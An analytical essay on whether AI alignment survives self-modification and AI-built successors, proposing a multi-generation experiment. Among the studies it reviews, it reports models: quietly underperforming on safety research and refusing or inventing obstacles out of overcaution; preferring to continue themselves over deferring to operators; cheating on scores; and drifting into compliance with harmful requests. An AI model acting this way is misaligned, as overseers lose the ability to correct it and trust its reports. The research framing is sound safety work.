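If countries and companies won't hold back, people will have to rely on shaping the systems they build. Step 4 of the argument for designing around self-modification is that they can. The theorems on goal preservation can't confirm this for today's models, which have no written utility function, but researchers can test it. They take a model that behaves in some intended way, let it change itself or work on another model, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

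### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can get better at its job and worse at refusing harmful requests, even if nobody attacks it. Shao, Ren and colleagues found this in systems that changed their memory, workflow or weights (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025).

The memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model for programming. The agent spent three rounds repairing software bugs and saved notes on the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

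A second system spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to organise ordinary coding work and settled on writing three answers and choosing among them. The choosing step favoured detailed answers, so it could pick complete malicious code over a simple simulation of the same thing.

In the weights experiment, models invented coding problems for themselves and trained on their attempts to solve them. Every model tested became less safe. Shao and colleagues followed two of them through 200 training steps and found that their safety declined gradually.

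| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe answers to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The fixes were light: an instruction to treat the notes in memory as references and not as rules, a safety reminder for the workflow, and a short round of safety training for the weights. The first two recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Stronger fixes might recover more, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

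A decline in safety can be difficult to detect because it isn't always gradual. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A safety check after 50 conversations would have found nothing wrong.

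Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for one task and reuse it in a riskier one. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This test had no earlier, safer baseline, so the result is evidence of carelessness more than of decline.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause of the memory effect. They let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, without changing any weights. All seven then complied with harmful requests more often on all three tests. On a test of harmful tasks in a web browser, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's compliance rate rose from 17% to 23% and GPT-4o's from 37% to 50%.

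The notes record how to get things done but rarely when to stop. A note on lighting a stove is harmless in itself, but it also helps an agent told to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Longer prompts can also confuse a model, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour was 51% with notes collected on the job and 38% with the extra instructions, which was close to its original rate.

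This control also suggests that the damage is reversible. Many notes about finishing tasks outweighed the agents' trained habit of refusing, but nothing indicates that the agents had acquired a new aim. Deleting the notes would restore most of the old behaviour, along with the old level of skill. But the agents didn't recover on their own, and in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. Adding notes about past refusals helped, although the agents then began to refuse harmless requests as well.

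A habit can also fade because an agent learns something that is correct in one setting and wrong in another. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a programming tool for hard mathematics. They then gave it rounds of easy problems, with a record of its past rewards in the prompt. They deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for answering directly, and awarded 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the model can solve an easy problem either way, answering directly scores half a point more. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

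After five rounds, the model's use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy from 59.2% to 45.2%. A version without the special training ended up using the tool more often (24.8%) and getting more answers right (50.3%). Tool use isn't a moral value, but people had deliberately trained the model to do it, and a few rounds of experience sharply reduced it without changing the weights.

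Han and colleagues ran a second experiment with groups of eight agents that could collude. Collusion made money if enough agents joined and lost money if too few did. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion cut the initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again as the agents saw one another profit. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed, which deterred the others. The trained restraint lasted better when collusion was unprofitable, which supports combining internal goals with external incentives.

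*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026; Moltbook is a social network for AI agents) argues more generally that in a closed society of agents that learn only from one another, nobody can assume that safety will stay constant, even if every agent starts out aligned. The experiments so far fit that claim, but most real agents also hear from people, who can correct them.

### How much self-modification is to blame

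An agent that never changes can fail too, so a fair test of self-modification needs one for comparison. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that were identical except that one could edit itself. Each assistant worked with a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. Depending on the trial, the self-editing assistant could change its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. Das and colleagues then stopped the editing and gave both assistants new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

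The self-editing assistants finished 47.2% of these tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged assistants. They also committed safety failures on 43.9% of the tasks, while the unchanged assistants committed none. This safety gap is much larger than should be expected in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues had searched for tasks on which the self-editing assistant failed and the unchanged one didn't. The search helps identify what can go wrong, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often failures happen in ordinary use.

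A better comparison includes every task the search tried. The self-editing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Only the self-editing assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242, so self-modification made the outcome worse about twice as often as it made it better. These tasks were still chosen to cause trouble, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

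The failure rate depended on what the assistant had changed. Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, changes to instructions in 38.8% and changes to memory in 37.1%. One assistant wrote a tool that should have hidden private details by default but hid them only if the user asked, so every later task that used the tool could leak them.

Das and colleagues also tried to catch failures by reading the assistants' written reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those that came from tools. An assistant's reasoning can show no sign of harm even when the assistant then runs a faulty program it wrote earlier. This is a problem for supervising self-modifying systems by reading their reasoning, because much of what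 a capable agent learns will end up as code.

### What a model would pass on

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short statements about what the word "I" refers to, then asked them what they would do if they had built a successor. In one version "I" meant the model's weights, and in others it meant the running program, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The training examples contained no wishes, intentions or value judgments.

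In the scenario, the model has built a much more capable successor and is about to retire. It can make the successor a continuation of itself, a system that puts the old model's instructions ahead of the operator's, or a system that follows the operator.

| What "I" meant in training | Own continuation | Obeys the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
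| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running program | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models chose continuation most often when the successor could count as the same "I". A successor has different weights and runs as a different program, but it can share its predecessor's family, goal or preferences. In another scenario, the specially trained models could influence which idea of "I" the successor learned, and they favoured their own 67% to 88% of the time.

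These results are the closest thing to an experimental test of Omohundro's argument that a system will try to pass on its goals. They partly support it, and they also show the drawback of this behaviour, since a model could pass on a mistaken goal in the same way. Training with only the message "you are your goal" made the models much less likely to let the successor follow the operator, who could correct the mistake.

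However, the models only answered multiple-choice questions and didn't build anything, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A model that says it would make a successor its continuation might act differently when given a real training run. The 96% figure is only limited reassurance for the same reason, and it also depends on the options offered. When Hao and Ho offered no option of deferring to the operator, the untrained models chose to keep their own preferences in the successor 98% of the time.

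### AI systems that repair other models

The best evidence for shaping comes from research in which one AI system improves the behaviour of another. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of fixing ten known faults in small models with two to seven billion weights. The faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

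Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result and the agents shared what they had learned. For each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

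Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes a root. A method that scored 0.8 on two tests and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one version of a fault and ignoring the others.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for reducing seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20%.

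Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, which could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed. They treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher, so they hardly need to outperform people to be useful.

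The repairs lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. A method was disqualified if it caused a clear drop in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to self-improvement. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on a broad test of behaviour to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

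A weaker model had thus done much of the work of aligning a stronger one. This is the most hopeful result in this area, because each generation would have to do the same if AI systems built their own successors. But Sonnet 5 was working towards the same test that produced the final score, and people had chosen that test. The early version had also already received some training in good behaviour. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A successor would get a great deal of such training, so the experiment doesn't show how long its good behaviour would last.

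The version they published as a paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. "Well-characterized" is important because the agents had benchmarks to work towards, and a fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retesting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

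### Safety research that goes wrong quietly

OpenAI found a case of poor work that was much harder to see. In August 2026, some of its researchers noticed that when they asked GPT-6 Astra to help with safety research, it dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, describes how OpenAI investigated.

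OpenAI wrote two versions of each programming task. The technical content was the same, but the names and comments in the code presented one version as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

The difference shrank as OpenAI left out certain attempts:

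| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a stated intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap is concentrated in attempts where Astra's reasoning contained some ethical doubt, often a brief one, and in most of those it never stated a decision to do less. Much safety research looks bad out of context. For example, researchers might train a model to evade monitoring so that they can build a better monitor. Over-caution is the simplest explanation for the gap, and it fits with the gap growing 50% when Astra was told to be careful. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as a strategy.

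Mowshowitz points out in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that a model which quietly weakens safety research could preserve misalignment from one generation to the next. This could happen even if the model isn't trying to produce a misaligned successor. It only has to do the safety work badly and the capability work well while its developers believe both are going to plan. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance, and the company would probably have learned of it later if its staff hadn't been doing similar work by other means.

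No one intended the gap, which was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training went on. The people running that training knew more about their intentions than an AI system would, and they still don't know exactly what caused the change.

No one noticed such reluctance in Chen and colleagues' agents, but their method wouldn't easily reveal it. A low score exposes an agent that holds back on a problem with a known solution, but on an open problem it could just mean that the problem is hard. OpenAI could measure the gap only because it had matched tasks to compare.

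*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems could produce a badly misleading case for a model's safety even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Developers who let agents do more and more of the research would collect evidence that looked convincing and conclude that a dangerous model was safe. The risk is greatest where no benchmark can show that a result is wrong, so someone has to judge the work itself.

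Models are not yet good at that kind of judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

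TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would work. Still, a model that can't predict experts' preferences is poorly suited to replace them in choosing research. The automated researchers did well with tests that people had picked, and the TASTE results suggest that people should continue to choose the tests.

Screening training data for safety isn't enough either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass the screening and still make a model misaligned.

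### Low risk for the wrong reason

None of this has caused a catastrophe, and METR thinks the danger from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. In October it reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct. It based this view mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

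METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had made a similar complaint about the earlier February edition, saying it did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

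This matters a great deal for the shaping strategy, because a model that is safe because its goals are good may stay safe as it improves. If it is safe because it can't do much damage, self-improvement removes that protection. METR's judgment therefore makes a good safety record so far weak evidence that shaping has worked, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's models have bad goals.

### An experiment over many generations

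No experiment so far covers the case in step 4. Most of the experiments use small models or change only the notes and tools around a larger one. The chains of changes are short, and people set the goals and choose the tests. No study follows alignment through many generations in which each model builds the next. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists this as an open question. It adds that if a system revises its rule for choosing successors, someone has to recheck any earlier guarantee.

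An experiment that addressed the question directly could work like this:

1. Researchers choose a set of intended behaviours, such as reporting mistakes honestly, refusing certain requests and accepting correction. Some of them should make it harder to get a high score on ordinary tasks, because those are the ones that self-improvement is likely to wear away.
2. The first model builds a more capable successor. It selects the data, writes the training code and decides when the result is good enough. The successor then builds the next model, and so on for at least 20 generations.
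3. After each generation, a separate team tests the behaviours with questions that no model in the chain has seen.
4. Halfway through, the researchers change one of the intended behaviours and see whether later models pass on the new version or the old one.
5. In a second set of chains, people build each successor with the same computing power.

The human-built chains are needed because Astra's gap appeared during ordinary training. Without them, nobody could tell whether the behaviours faded because an AI system was in charge or because long training weakens them anyway.

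Developers should compare each model with the first one. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring self-improvement, does this to catch small changes that add up to a large one. Suppose the first model reports 95% of its mistakes, and each successor reports two percentage points fewer than the model before it. Every successor would pass a check that allowed a drop of three points from one model to the next, but the 20th would report only 55% of its mistakes.

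Long chains also reveal risks too small to find in a single step. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of disappearing in each generation, about 82% of chains will still have it after 20 generations. If the chance is 5%, only about 36% will. In a test of ten chains, the behaviour would therefore last in about eight at the 1% rate and about four at the 5% rate. Ten single-step trials would probably show no failures at either rate, though a failure is more likely at 5%.

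The researchers would also have to check that their tests work. In a few chains, they could secretly train the first model to have a known fault, such as favouring one company's products, and see whether the testing team found it. If the team missed the planted faults, its clean results for the other chains would be weak evidence that those chains had no faults.

The cost depends on the size of the models. One of Chen and colleagues' searches used five agents for up to 48 hours and cost about $960 in model fees. Twenty in a row would cost about $19,000, so ten such chains would cost less than $200,000, plus chip rental. But in those searches, a frontier model trained a small one. In the experiment proposed here, every model has to be able to do the research, and a model with a few billion weights can't. For now, that probably means a frontier company would have to run the experiment, or give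 outsiders a model and a great deal of computing power.

If the behaviours lasted in nearly every chain, that would be the first direct evidence for step 4, at least for models that the testing team could still understand. A more capable successor might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. If the behaviours faded, developers could use the generation where fading began to estimate roughly how many generations they could allow before people had to step in.
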